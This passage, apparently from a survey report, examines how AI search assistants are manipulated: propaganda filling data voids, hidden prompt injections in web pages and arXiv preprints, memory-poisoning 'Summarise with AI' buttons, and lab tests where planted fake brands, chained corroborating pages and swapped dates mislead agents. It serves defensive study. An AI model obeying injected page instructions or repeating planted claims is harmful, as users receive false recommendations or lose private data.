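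Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested the theory in a smaller audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. They reasoned that if flooding had shaped the chatbots generally, the network should appear in answers to many kinds of question. They combined broad questions on heavily reported subjects, such as supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, with specific ones, such as whether NATO had a facility in a particular Ukrainian town. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim false or unverified. These references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. They conclude that data voids explain the citations better than flooding does.

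Much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from the questions used. NewsGuard tested only claims that the network was known to promote, and a third of its prompts came from a simulated propagandist. Its figure therefore measures how chatbots handle hard cases, not how often someone asking about Ukraine gets propaganda. The two audits are much closer on links, at 12% and 8%. NewsGuard's numbers also slightly weaken the flooding theory. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, but at most 56 of them linked to the network, so in at least 90 or so the claim may have come from somewhere else.

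The small audit covered only a few topics at one moment, and a company can change its search results or block a group of sites at any time. The audit also did not test flooding directly, which would require varying the number of pages while holding everything else constant.

The two explanations are also less opposed than the dispute suggests. A network that publishes millions of articles will have pages on thousands of obscure questions that nobody else has addressed, so flooding can be an easy way to fill data voids. Liu and colleagues' test on Sohu suggests that volume helps when there is no competition, but there is no comparable evidence that it overwhelms good reporting on a well-covered subject. A news organisation may therefore do more good with a short factual article on an obscure rumour than with another article on a famous one.

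Neither audit measured speed, but timing matters in a more recent case. Less than three weeks before the American midterm elections, *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reported that researchers had found a coordinated network of fake local news sites in 14 states. The researchers believed it was meant to make chatbots favour certain candidates. Johnson describes the aim as training the chatbots, but training would have been too slow for anything published that autumn. A chatbot could have passed a new article about a county race to voters before election day only by finding it through search, and local races get less coverage than most.

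### Instructions hidden in pages and preprints

All the campaigns described so far relied on false claims. Indirect prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions to the AI system reading it, is harder to count because human visitors often can't see the instructions.

Google's security researchers searched Common Crawl's collection of web pages for known patterns of instructions aimed at AI systems and published the results in *AI Threats in the Wild* (2026). Most of what they found was not dangerous, including pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away from a site, and attempts by businesses to get a better write-up. A smaller group of malicious pages tried to make an AI agent leak data or destroy files, mostly by crude means. This group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A search for known patterns misses new ones, and finding an instruction in an archive does not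 show whether any assistant obeyed it.

Ordinary companies use a related method. In *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (2026), Microsoft describes web pages with a "Summarise with AI" button that also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies. It did not establish how often the instructions changed a later recommendation.

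In the best-known case, Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that 17 preprints on arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge the paper favourably. The preprints came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most were in computer science. The instructions were in white text on a white background or in text too small to read. ArXiv was already receiving more than 20,000 papers a month, so 17 is a tiny share, although the search would have missed instructions with less obvious wording.

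There is no public evidence that any of the 17 papers got a better review because of its hidden text, but the method can work. In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers that made AI tools insert telltale phrases into reviews. They then rejected 497 papers belonging to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but whose reviews contained those phrases. Those reviewers had given the files to an AI tool themselves, so the result is only weak evidence that the method works on pages an assistant finds by searching.

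### Why a single visit can be enough

A false claim has to last, because the seller of Ulvexa needs the post to be indexed, match what parents ask and be selected again for each new parent. It helps if other pages seem to agree and if the site has a record that search engines trust. All of this takes time, during which an editor, a moderator or a competitor may notice the post.

An instruction on a web page can cause harm in a single visit. Suppose an assistant that can read a user's email opens a page containing an instruction to forward messages. If the assistant obeys, it can forward them within seconds, and deleting the page an hour later doesn't undo the damage. The page doesn't need a good reputation or supporting sources, because nobody has to believe it. The assistant does have to open the page, so discovery and ranking still matter unless the user supplies the link or the attacker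 can add text, such as a comment, to a page that assistants already visit.

False claims do much of their harm by persisting, whereas an injected instruction may do nearly all of its harm the first time it is fetched. However, Chen and colleagues found that vendors reuse pages downloaded for one user when answering others, so an instruction that was online for ten minutes could in principle reach people who asked hours later. They did not test injection, and vendors may filter the text before storing it.

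The surveys can also miss such pages because they are short-lived. An archive that crawls a page once a month will usually miss text that was there for an afternoon.

### Campaigns that nobody detects

Published reports cover only the campaigns that somebody noticed, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others. People complain when shoes they paid for never arrive, and Ask Silver's discovery began with its users. But someone who buys a mediocre keyboard on an assistant's recommendation has no reason to suspect anything. Published reports therefore probably overrepresent fraud compared with covert marketing, which may be far more common.

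Investigators also look where they expect to find problems. Netcraft tested banks and large retailers because criminals impersonate them, and NewsGuard tested claims it already knew to be Russian propaganda. Multiplying the rates they found by the number of questions people ask every day would therefore give a meaningless total.

Investigators who find a suspicious page can rarely prove why it exists. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer shows the address of the page it cites, but not who paid for the page or who owns the account. The same glowing review could come from a satisfied customer, an ordinary marketing department or a GEO vendor. Some researchers behind the 17 preprints disputed what their hidden text was for, and one defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who relied on AI.

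Liu and colleagues suggest several warning signs: accounts that suddenly change subject, nearly identical posts on different platforms within minutes, and new pages that assistants cite unusually fast. They recommend using these signs to decide what to examine first, since none of them proves intent. A genuine product launch can also produce dozens of similar posts on the same morning. Liu and colleagues could trace the posts in their test purchase from payment to answer only because they were the customer.

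## Surveys of which sources assistants cite

Citation surveys start from assistants' answers, whereas reports of fraud and propaganda start from a suspicious page. Researchers ask assistants a fixed set of questions, collect every link and classify the linked pages. Most of those pages are harmless, but the counts help show how new the cited pages are and how easily a stranger could have published in the places assistants cite.

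### Who could have posted there

In March 2026, before planting their articles, Liu and colleagues asked each of their ten assistants 120 questions. The questions, about half in English and half in Chinese, covered product recommendations, technical facts, news, and people's experiences or opinions. The answers contained 17,211 links to 6,356 websites.

A few websites received a large share of the links, but the share varied by assistant. The 20 most-cited websites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's links and 70.8% of Wenxin's. Wenxin gave 20% of its links to Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by Baidu, which also runs Wenxin. ChatGPT gave 3.2% of its links to its most-cited website, Wikipedia. On average, two assistants shared about six or seven of their top 20 websites, so an attacker who wants to reach users of all ten assistants has to post in several places.

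On average, ordinary users could publish on 8.2 of an assistant's ten most-cited websites. To find out how hard this was, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 platforms in April and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen of the 22 platforms had low or medium barriers to both registering and posting. On 18 platforms, review took minutes or caused no visible delay.

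Medium, for example, asked only for an email address and allowed two posts a day. Reddit also asked only for an email address, but new users need "karma" (points that other users award) before they can post freely, and moderators delete many posts. Toutiao, Doubao's most-cited website, required at least 1,000 followers. That rule keeps newcomers out, but the vendor in the $14 test purchase used established accounts to place four of its 13 posts there.

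The researchers checked websites rather than individual pages, so the figures of 82% and 15 out of 22 don't measure the share of cited pages that strangers wrote. For example, a link to YouTube may lead to a hospital's official channel. They also chose the 22 platforms largely because people could apparently post there. A site that is easy to publish on may still be hard to get cited from, as the researchers found when assistants ignored 40 posts on their own WordPress site.

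### Conflicting results on forums

Reddit received 572 links in that survey and was the most-cited website for both Google's assistant and Grok. In contrast, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports that when two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, answered questions from people seeking advice, only 18 of their 4,932 links (0.4%) led to Reddit. The models linked much more often to official sites, such as those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Britain's National Health Service.

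Some assistants also seem to link to forums less often than Google does. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues classified the sources that Google and AI assistants gave for 300 questions about consumer electronics. Social and community sites made up 34% of Google's results, but 8% of the links from GPT-4o and 1% of those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of assistants, since only four of the ten that Liu and colleagues tested cited Reddit at all. Results also depend on how researchers reach an assistant. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compares programming interfaces with consumer products on questions about mental health. Through the interfaces, 19.8% of answers had no link, compared with 7.3% in the products. The interfaces' answers linked to 1,003 websites, and the products' answers linked to 1,713. Gemini and Perplexity's models behaved much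 like their products. OpenAI's small model searched for only about half of the requests, so tests through OpenAI's interface may be a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users see.

The sources also vary with the subject of the question. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 160,860 citations from Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen for *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* News media received 28.8% of them, social media and independent creators 16.4%, and government sites 4.5%. On legal questions, the government share rose to 14.7%. The researchers work for a company that monitors AI search. Their categories do not cleanly separate sites that let outsiders post from sites that don't, because a portal like Sohu carries news but also accepts outside posts.

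Publishers with editors can also publish AI-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran the pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through a detector of AI-written text, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated page may be accurate, but the result suggests that being machine-written does little to stop a page from being cited.

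### Publishers in political answers

In political questions, the party's own website is an obvious source that outsiders cannot edit. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, measured how often assistants used it and what they cited instead. They wrote 20 questions about policy and ideology and asked them about nine Japanese and five American parties. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.0 answered each question five times on 4 September 2025, which made 4,200 answers. The researchers sorted the cited publishers into five classes:

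- **Primary:** the website of the party in the question.
- **Opponent:** the website of a rival party.
- **Low barrier:** platforms and self-owned sites where people publish freely, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs.
- **Medium barrier:** news media and companies, which have some editorial process.
- **High barrier:** universities and governments.

According to their summary, about 30% of citations go to low-barrier sources, where publishing requires no more than registration. That figure matches only Gemini's answers about American parties. In all but one of the other cases, the published shares are either lower or leave less than 30% for low-barrier sources.

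*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round from May 2026, with 33 questions, 13 parties and a newer Gemini model. The researchers also gave the assistants three user profiles, and collected 3,861 answers in total. The table shows the low-barrier share in both rounds. The "at most" figures are what remains after subtracting the shares the researchers give for other classes.

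| Assistant | Country | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | United States | 30.9% | 12.9% |
| Gemini | Japan | 19.9% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5 | United States | At most 7.9% | 0.1% or less |
| GPT-5 | Japan | 7.2% | 0.1% or less |
| Claude | United States | At most 39.6% | At most 24.2% |
| Claude | Japan | At most 19.8% | At most 9.2% |

Gemini's fall in the United States may not mean the model improved, because the questions changed too. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5 is more convincing, since it appears in both countries and both rounds. The user's supposed political views and knowledge made almost no difference.

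How often assistants linked to a party's own site depended heavily on which party the question was about. When the second round asked about the Republican Party, the party's site received 0.9% of the links from Claude and from Gemini, and 10.3% of those from GPT-5. For the other four American parties combined, the shares were 21.3% for Claude, 19.8% for Gemini and 86.8% for GPT-5. Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to attack. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of the links that Claude and Gemini gave in place of the party's site went to medium-barrier publishers, where a stranger cannot simply post. The comparison group also consists of the Democrats and three small parties that get little press coverage, so assistants have fewer alternatives to those parties' own sites.

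Both studies acknowledge that the high-barrier class does not separate preprints from peer-reviewed papers, so the bixonimania preprints could have counted as sources that are difficult to manipulate.

Both rounds also measured how closely each cited page matched the answer, using the most similar pair of sentences. Low-barrier pages tended to match less closely. In GPT-5's answers about Japanese parties in 2026, for instance, party websites supplied 42.1% of the weakly matching citations and 89.2% of the strongly matching ones. Low-barrier pages may therefore contribute little to the answers that cite them. But the method compares the wording and meaning of single sentences, so it can miss a forum thread's influence on an answer's overall slant.

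### How old the cited pages are

*New Study* (Law, 2025), from the marketing-tools company Ahrefs, is the largest survey of page ages but is now mainly of historical interest. It analysed about 17 million citations from AI services and ordinary Google results in July 2025. The pages that assistants cited were 1,064 days old on average, 25.7% less than the 1,432-day average for Google's results.

The figure for assistants excludes Google's AI Overviews, which cited slightly older pages than ordinary search did. It is a plain average of five numbers, two of them for ChatGPT, and is not weighted by how many links each service gave. Law's own table lists Google's results at 1,416 days rather than 1,432, which would make the difference 24.9%.

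Ahrefs' dates are doubtful. It counted a page as published on the day its crawler first saw it. For one type of ChatGPT link, the pages averaged 958 days since publication but 989 days since their last update. A page can't be updated before it is published, so the two averages must come from different sets of pages or from records that disagree.

A mean of nearly three years is also a poor guide to the age of a typical page, because a few very old pages can raise it a lot. Later studies report medians, which are much lower. Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, measured the ages of cited pages for a company that tracks AI citations for software firms.

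| Study | Questions | Median age of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Rankings of electronics | 62 to 90 days (Google results: 130) |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Rankings of cars | 148 to 217 days (Google results: 493) |
| Moore and Dunne | Business software | 5.1 months (Claude) to 8.0 months (ChatGPT) |
| Zhen and colleagues | Chinese questions with high, medium and low time sensitivity | 18, 52 and 101 days |

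The first two rows are from the academic comparison by University of Toronto researchers, who put 100 questions on each subject to GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and ran the same questions through Google. The assistants cited newer pages than Google in both subjects, but many pages had no usable date. In the car test, 519 of Google's 932 pages had none. With more than half the dates missing, the true median could be almost anything, so the gap of roughly a year between Google and the assistants is uncertain. The electronics result is firmer, though 38% of Google's pages there were undated too.

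No assistant consistently cites the newest sources. ChatGPT cited the newest pages in Law's count and the oldest in Moore and Dunne's. The subject seems to matter at least as much as the assistant, since the same three assistants cited pages more than twice as old for cars as for electronics.

### Two dates for one page

Seer Interactive's *Study* (2026) shows how much depends on which date a researcher uses. The agency, which sells GEO services, collected pages that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited between March and June 2026 in answers relevant to four clients: a pet retailer, a holiday-rental marketplace, an energy provider and a bank. It found both a publication date and an update date for 4,124 pages. By last update, 72% were less than a year old. By first publication, only 42% were. (A figure of 75% from the same study covers a larger set of 7,683 pages with an update date.)

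An edit can make an old page look new. If a bank wrote a mortgage guide in 2019 and corrected one telephone number in May 2026, the guide counts as a month old in June, although nearly all its text is seven years old. Some publishing software changes the date even when the text stays the same. Seer Interactive read its dates from page markup, sitemaps and server headers, all of which the site's owner controls.

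An old page can also carry new content. Suppose the seller of Ulvexa buys a blog with a popular 2018 article about children's sleep and adds a paragraph about the supplement. The false claim would be new, but the page would keep its original publication date, its address and its links from other sites. The scammers who put false airline numbers on hacked university sites gained a similar advantage. Publication dates alone would make these pages look old, and update dates alone would not distinguish them from the corrected mortgage guide. Measuring the age of a claim requires comparing saved versions of the page, which none of these surveys did.

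Seer Interactive concludes that refreshing old pages works better than writing new ones, but its data do not establish this because it did not measure pages that the assistants ignored. If commercial websites update 72% of their pages every year anyway, the assistants may have no preference for updated pages. Moore and Dunne's results show that cited pages can be fairly young even when assistants do not favor the newer pages of a website. In their data, older pages had slightly more citations than newer pages of the same website. Laboratory tests are needed to determine whether models prefer newer text when all else is equal.

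The agency also left out pages with fewer than three citations, which would exclude many pages that had only just begun to appear in answers. It found that pages cited in all four months had been updated less recently than those cited in only one. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, since a page published in May cannot have been cited in March.

### What page age says about speed

If a page's publication date is right, the page took no longer to reach an AI answer than its age when the assistant cited it. Of the dated pages that Zhen and colleagues studied, 32% were no more than 30 days old, compared with 61% for highly time-sensitive questions. All of those pages had been crawled, indexed and selected within a month of publication.

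The researchers summarise the ages with a curve in which the number of cited pages that are *d* days old is proportional to e^(−λ*d*). The half-life, ln 2 / λ, is the increase in age that halves this number. They estimate it at 39 days for highly time-sensitive questions and 68 days for the least sensitive. The 39-day half-life understates how heavily answers to the highly time-sensitive questions relied on recent pages. It implies that only about 41% of the cited pages would be under 30 days old, but the researchers found 61%.

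The typical age of cited pages does not show how quickly new pages reach answers, however. A page that first reaches an answer after two days and stays in use for a year adds many citations at ages of 100, 200 and 300 days, while pages that never reach an answer add none. A median of 62 days could therefore come from assistants that take less than a day to pick up most of the pages they end up using, or from assistants that take several weeks. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same questions repeatedly from the day of publication, as in the field experiments.

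### From a link to the text of an answer

A citation doesn't prove that the assistant used the page. DeepSeek and Yuanbao mark which source supports which passage, but Zhen and colleagues found that 39.3% of the sources those two listed had no such mark anywhere in the answer. The researchers also used a language model to rate citations from all four assistants, and it rated 55.1% as contributing little or nothing identifiable. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) also treats the presence of a link as too weak a measure by itself.

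The loss is large for brand names, which many GEO customers pay to get into answers. Only 8.3% of the brands mentioned in the cited pages also appeared in the answer, and the rate fell to 2.1% for brands that only one cited page mentioned. Conversely, 13% of the brand mentions in answers matched none of the cited pages, so the model may have known those brands from training.

A citation of an open platform also doesn't mean that the assistant repeated a falsehood. The page may be accurate, or the assistant may have linked to it to reject its claim, as chatbots usually did with the Pravda network in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues. None of the surveys of openness checked whether the cited posts were true, so they measure how often assistants cite platforms that attackers could post on, but not how often attackers succeed.

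Totals can also mislead, because assistants that cite more pages count for more. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) warns that two citation figures can differ simply because they average over different things. In Liu and colleagues' survey, Grok gave 52 links per question and Qwen fewer than seven, so Grok alone supplied 36% of the links. Among the 396,188 citations in *What Drives AI Citations?*, the study of questions about US home internet, Gemini cited about ten pages per answer and ChatGPT two. A pooled percentage would mostly describe Gemini, which sent 83% of its citations to third-party sites, whereas ChatGPT sent 64% to the internet providers' own websites.

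Choosing representative questions is the hardest part of these surveys, because AI companies do not publish what their users ask. Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to their four types of question and do not claim that real users ask them in equal numbers. Allaham and Diakopoulos came closer to real use with 712 questions that real people had written, but they kept only questions on politics, health and the environment that were relevant to the United States. The mix of questions can change a result severalfold. Suppose forums receive 10% of the links in answers to questions of opinion and 1% in answers to questions of fact, and every answer has the same number of links. A survey with equal numbers of each type would put the forums' share at 5.5%. If only one real question in ten asks for an opinion, the true share is 1.9%.

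## Laboratory tests of models given a new false page

In laboratory tests, researchers add a false page to a set of search results, give the results to a model and measure the adoption rate, which is the share of answers that endorse the false claim. Because the researchers supply the page, they know the model received it. When a page planted on the public web never shows up in an answer, the people who planted it usually can't tell whether the search missed it or the model read and rejected it. Laboratory tests also keep false pages off the public web, but they can't show how long a new page takes to reach anyone.

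### What the researchers planted

In a June 2026 study, Luo and Chen measured how often 12 models recommend a brand that does not exist. For each of 225 real products, from phones to restaurant meals, they saved ten pages from a live search in Chinese. On the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one and kept the address, the length and the rest of the text the same. The invented brand appeared in 42.7% of answers on average, with a range of 13.3% to 73.8% across models. It ranked first in 57% of the answers that included it. It appeared in none of 275 answers based on unaltered pages, so the change of name caused the recommendations.

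Also in June, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that could search again if the first results were inadequate. The 44 questions asked for a product or service in health, finance, law or consumer technology. The study ran each question once with clean results and six times with different kinds of planted content, for a total of 308 cases per model. Depending on the model, the planted content succeeded in 0.0% to 31.4% of the attacked cases.

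The other two studies tested deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, May 2026) tested three open systems, all running GPT-4o-mini. The researchers added about 13 words of praise for an invented product or business to the search preview of a page that users can edit, often a Reddit thread. They added the words only when the system's search had returned that page, so the study measured retrieval as well as adoption.

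Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote false documents for 100 research tasks. Each task had one false conclusion, such as that a chemistry program had gained a nonexistent feature. No report adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7% did with one, averaged over six combinations of agent software and model. Reports that only mentioned or disputed the conclusion did not count as adopting it.

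| Study (2026) | Tested | Questions | Planted content | Answers that adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May | Three deep-research systems | 176 | A sentence on one user-editable page | 21.7% to 37.1%, by system |
| Chen, Ren and colleagues, June | 13 models that can search | 44, each with six kinds of attack | One or three false results out of ten | 0.0% to 31.4%, by model |
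| Luo and Chen, June | 12 models with ten fixed pages | 225 | An invented brand on the top three pages | 13.3% to 73.8%, by model |
| Zhu and colleagues, July | Two agent frameworks with three models each | 100 | One false document | 54.7% on average |

### The same model can come first and last

Gemini 3 Flash did worst of the 13 models in one June study and best of the 12 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the planted claims in the tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, but in Luo and Chen's tests it recommended invented brands in 49.8% of its answers.

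Differences in test design probably explain much of this. A model that can search again may find clean pages, but Luo and Chen's models had only the ten pages they were given. The false text also differed. Chen, Ren and colleagues had an AI model write new promotional content, and Sonnet 4.6 flagged such content as possibly coordinated. Luo and Chen changed only a name inside genuine pages, so there was no promotional writing to notice. When they instead replaced whole pages with synthetic reviews, every model except Sonnet 4.6 (11 of the 12) recommended the fake brand more often. Sonnet 4.6 may be good at spotting fake reviews but no better than other models at spotting a false name in a real one.

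A model's low rate on one kind of question also doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed a planted claim in only 0.8% of the main cases. Chen, Ren and colleagues then asked it to recommend add-ons for AI agent software, with three false pages promoting a nonexistent add-on. It recommended that add-on in 17 of 18 cases. The newer GPT-5.5 did so in 16, and Sonnet 4.6 in none.

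Sonnet 4.6's caution also led it to reject true information. In a related test with clean search results, it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw, a real agent program, or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases. A model that distrusts anything unfamiliar can get a perfect score for resisting false pages, but it would also distrust many true new pages, because they are often about unfamiliar things.

### Instructions, plain claims and apparent authority

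Chen, Ren and colleagues found that instructions hidden in a page's code succeeded in 0.3% of cases across the 13 models. Statements of supposed fact hidden in the same places succeeded in 2.4% of cases, and for Gemini 3 Flash the rate rose from 2.3% to 18.2%. A single false page that posed as an institution's, with nothing hidden, succeeded in 14.2% of cases. Models seem to have become fairly good at ignoring instructions in web pages, but false claims do not look like instructions and succeeded more often.

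Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in July in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They tried to move a real business, such as a hotel or restaurant, to the top of a model's recommendations by editing one of the pages the model received. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 put the business first in 62 of 124 trials, and plain ranking claims generally worked better than instructions. This 50% success rate depended on repeated attempts, because an automated attacker could revise the page up to 20 times after seeing how the model had ranked the business. The successful versions worked again about 80% of the time when the researchers gave them to the models in fresh sessions.

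The name and format of a source matter too. Zhu and colleagues kept each false conclusion the same while changing the institution that had supposedly published it and the style of the document:

| Apparent authority of the institution | Reports that adopted the conclusion | Style of the document | Reports that adopted the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 61.0% | Research paper | 61.0% |
| Medium | 57.7% | Blog | 53.0% |
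| Low | 46.2% | News article | 44.0% |
| | | Social media post | 37.5% |

Google's Gemini Deep Research, which the researchers tested separately, was far more sensitive to the institution's apparent authority. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when that authority was high, 46% when it was medium and 8% when it was low.

The result for research papers fits the history of bixonimania, whose inventor chose preprints as well as blogs. However, the documents styled as papers had an abstract and methodological detail, while the posts made the same claims in a few lines. Some of the 23.5-percentage-point gap could therefore come from the amount of supporting detail rather than the academic look. The comparison of institutions does not have this problem, because the researchers told the model that wrote the documents to keep the quality the same at every level of authority.

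### How many pages agree, and where they stand

Adding a second and third false page can make an attack succeed much more often if the pages look like separate sources. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with one, two or three pages that promoted the same product and appeared to come from different sources. One page succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating a single institution's page two or three times made almost no difference. Across all 13 models, the most successful attack, with a 37.2% success rate, used a chain of three pages. A supposed authority made the claim, a review cited the authority and a forum post cited both, but the citations added no evidence because all three pages had the same origin.

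Zhu and colleagues found hardly any such increase. Average adoption rose from 54.7% with one document to 61.0% with three, then fell to 58.3% with five. The type of question may account for the difference. In a shopping question, the fake product competes with many real ones for a place in the answer, and extra pages help it. Many of the false research conclusions concerned a method or result that did not exist, so there may have been few pages about it to outweigh, as in a data void. But Gemini Deep Research's adoption rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three on the same tasks, so the type of question can't be the whole explanation.

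The studies also disagree about whether a page's position in the search results matters. Luo and Chen tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with questions about digital products, placing one altered page at each of the ten positions in turn. The two most easily misled models included the fake brand in 27% of their answers when the page came first, but in only 1% to 4% when it was anywhere lower. Chen, Ren and colleagues found no significant effect of position. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, adoption was 66.2% with the false documents at the top of the list and 64.5% with them at the bottom.

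However, both studies that found no effect of position planted up to three pages at a time. A lone false page near the bottom of a list competes with everything above it, whereas three pages that agree may stand out wherever they are. If ranking first does matter for a lone page, outsiders have a fair chance of being able to write on the top-ranked page. In Luo and Chen's searches, the first result was a forum, blog or other user-written page 52.4% of the time, about twice the share at any lower position.

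### What the model already knows

The fake brands did best where models had no settled view of the real ones. In Luo and Chen's test they got into 81.7% of answers about restaurant meals but only 22.8% of those about phones and computers. To examine the reason, the researchers asked six models for brand recommendations without giving them any pages, then compared each pair of lists:

overlap = brands on both lists ÷ brands on at least one list

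If one model names brands A, B and C and another names B, C and D, they share two of the four brands, an overlap of 0.5. Across the 15 product categories, fewer fakes succeeded where overlap was higher (a correlation of −0.65). Fifteen categories is a small sample, and those with high overlap may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a few large companies dominate the phone market, while the restaurant questions concerned a single city, Shenzhen.

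Zhang and colleagues saw a similar contrast. Once a system had retrieved the edited page, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, while an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in 0% to 30%. They suspect that models are more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies, but did not test this.

A model has no prior knowledge of a product invented last week, but it can have knowledge of the product's field. A model with firm knowledge of children's sleep medicines might leave Ulvexa out of a general list of them, much as the models usually left out the fake phones. That knowledge would be less useful to a parent who asks what Ulvexa is, because there is no real Ulvexa for the model to recall.

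### More reasoning, mixed results

Luo and Chen ran two small models on the same 225 products, with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning increased recommendations of the fake brand by 18 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B and by 9 in GLM-4.6V-Flash, although it might be expected to help models catch a fake.

Yet reasoning was longest when a model considered the fake brand and rejected it, about six times as long as when it recommended the brand. A little reasoning may make a model more likely to accept the false page, while much more may lead it to reject the page. It is equally possible that the model reasoned for longer because it was already treating the brand as doubtful. Only the comparison with reasoning on and off deliberately changes the amount of reasoning, and it covers just two small models.

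Models can also make a false claim look better supported than it was on the page. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended an invented brand and described it as popular in technical forums or proven in drop tests, though the altered pages contained neither claim. A user who saw only the answer would think several independent groups had approved the product.

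Many of these failures happened even though the model could recognise the falsehood. Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading when asked to check it. Three of those models then ran the research agents and still adopted the documents' conclusions. An agent that can check a document when asked doesn't necessarily do so while using it in a long report.

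Agents also adopted the false documents' conclusion more often when the documents arrived late. They did so in 40.5% of reports when the documents were in the first search results, and in 85.5% when the documents came after the last ordinary search, just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that sees a false claim early may find better evidence in later searches, but after the last search it has no more chances to look for any.

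### Why the newest page is not always right

Many older tests of conflicting information use outdated pages as the false ones. For example, a model might have to name the current holder of a record using the right page and others from earlier years. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined two such benchmarks in October and found that nearly all the wrong pages were older than the right one. A model could therefore get the answer by choosing the newest page without comparing any evidence, but this strategy would always fail when the newest page was an attacker's.

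They built a benchmark in which this shortcut fails. It has 144 questions about facts that change quickly, and every question comes with pages that contain the right answer. Around these the researchers put up to 20 misleading pages of four types:

- **Outdated pages** were once correct.
- **Near misses** answer a similar question, such as one about a single country instead of the world, and are often newer than the right page.
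- **Republished pages** repeat an outdated claim under a new date.
- **Fabricated pages** are copies of the right page with a name or number changed.

One question is about the record for most Album of the Year wins. Before February 2024, two people were tied for it with four wins each. The outdated page reports the tie with its old date, the republished page presents it as news from 2026, and the fabricated page gives the record to a third person with six wins.

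The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. None of the models could search for more pages.

| Pages given to the model | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With republished and fabricated pages added | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
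| The same pages with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini lost about 6 points when given only outdated pages and about 37 when given the full mixture with hidden addresses. The mixtures were similar in size and length. In a separate check, changing the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 had no significant effect, so the type of page probably accounts for most of the drop. A benchmark that uses only outdated pages would greatly overstate how robust these models are.

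In the fourth row, accuracy fell by more than 25 points for each model, even though the republished and fabricated pages had obviously suspicious made-up addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". Real propagandists and scammers choose much more convincing names.

In one variation, Hu and colleagues recovered part of the loss by having a reasoning model judge each page's relevance and reliability before the answer. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 43.1% to 57.6% on the mixture with visible addresses. This supports the evidence from the research agents that models can often judge a page when they have to, but don't always do so unprompted.

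### Changing only the date

Citation surveys could not show whether assistants favor newer text or just find more of it. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates on correct and outdated pages without changing the text, the models' accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. The displayed date, and not just the content, therefore affected which page the models relied on.

This is evidence of a freshness preference, but the preference may be reasonable, because the questions were about current facts and a recent date is a good reason to trust a page on those. The experiment doesn't show whether a newer date would help a page on a question whose answer never changes. The model also already had the pages, so the 7.3 points measure the date's effect on the answer, not on search ranking. A search engine could prefer newer pages more strongly than the model does, or not at all.

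In a separate test with republished and fabricated pages, swapping the web addresses of right and wrong pages lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. Addresses may affect models more than dates do, but the two tests used different false pages, so their results are not directly comparable. Dates are easier for an attacker to exploit, because anyone can put today's date on an old article, while using a well-known address requires a hacked site or an open platform.

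### From adoption to actual risk

An adoption rate applies only to answers for which the model had the false page. The chance that a user gets the false claim is

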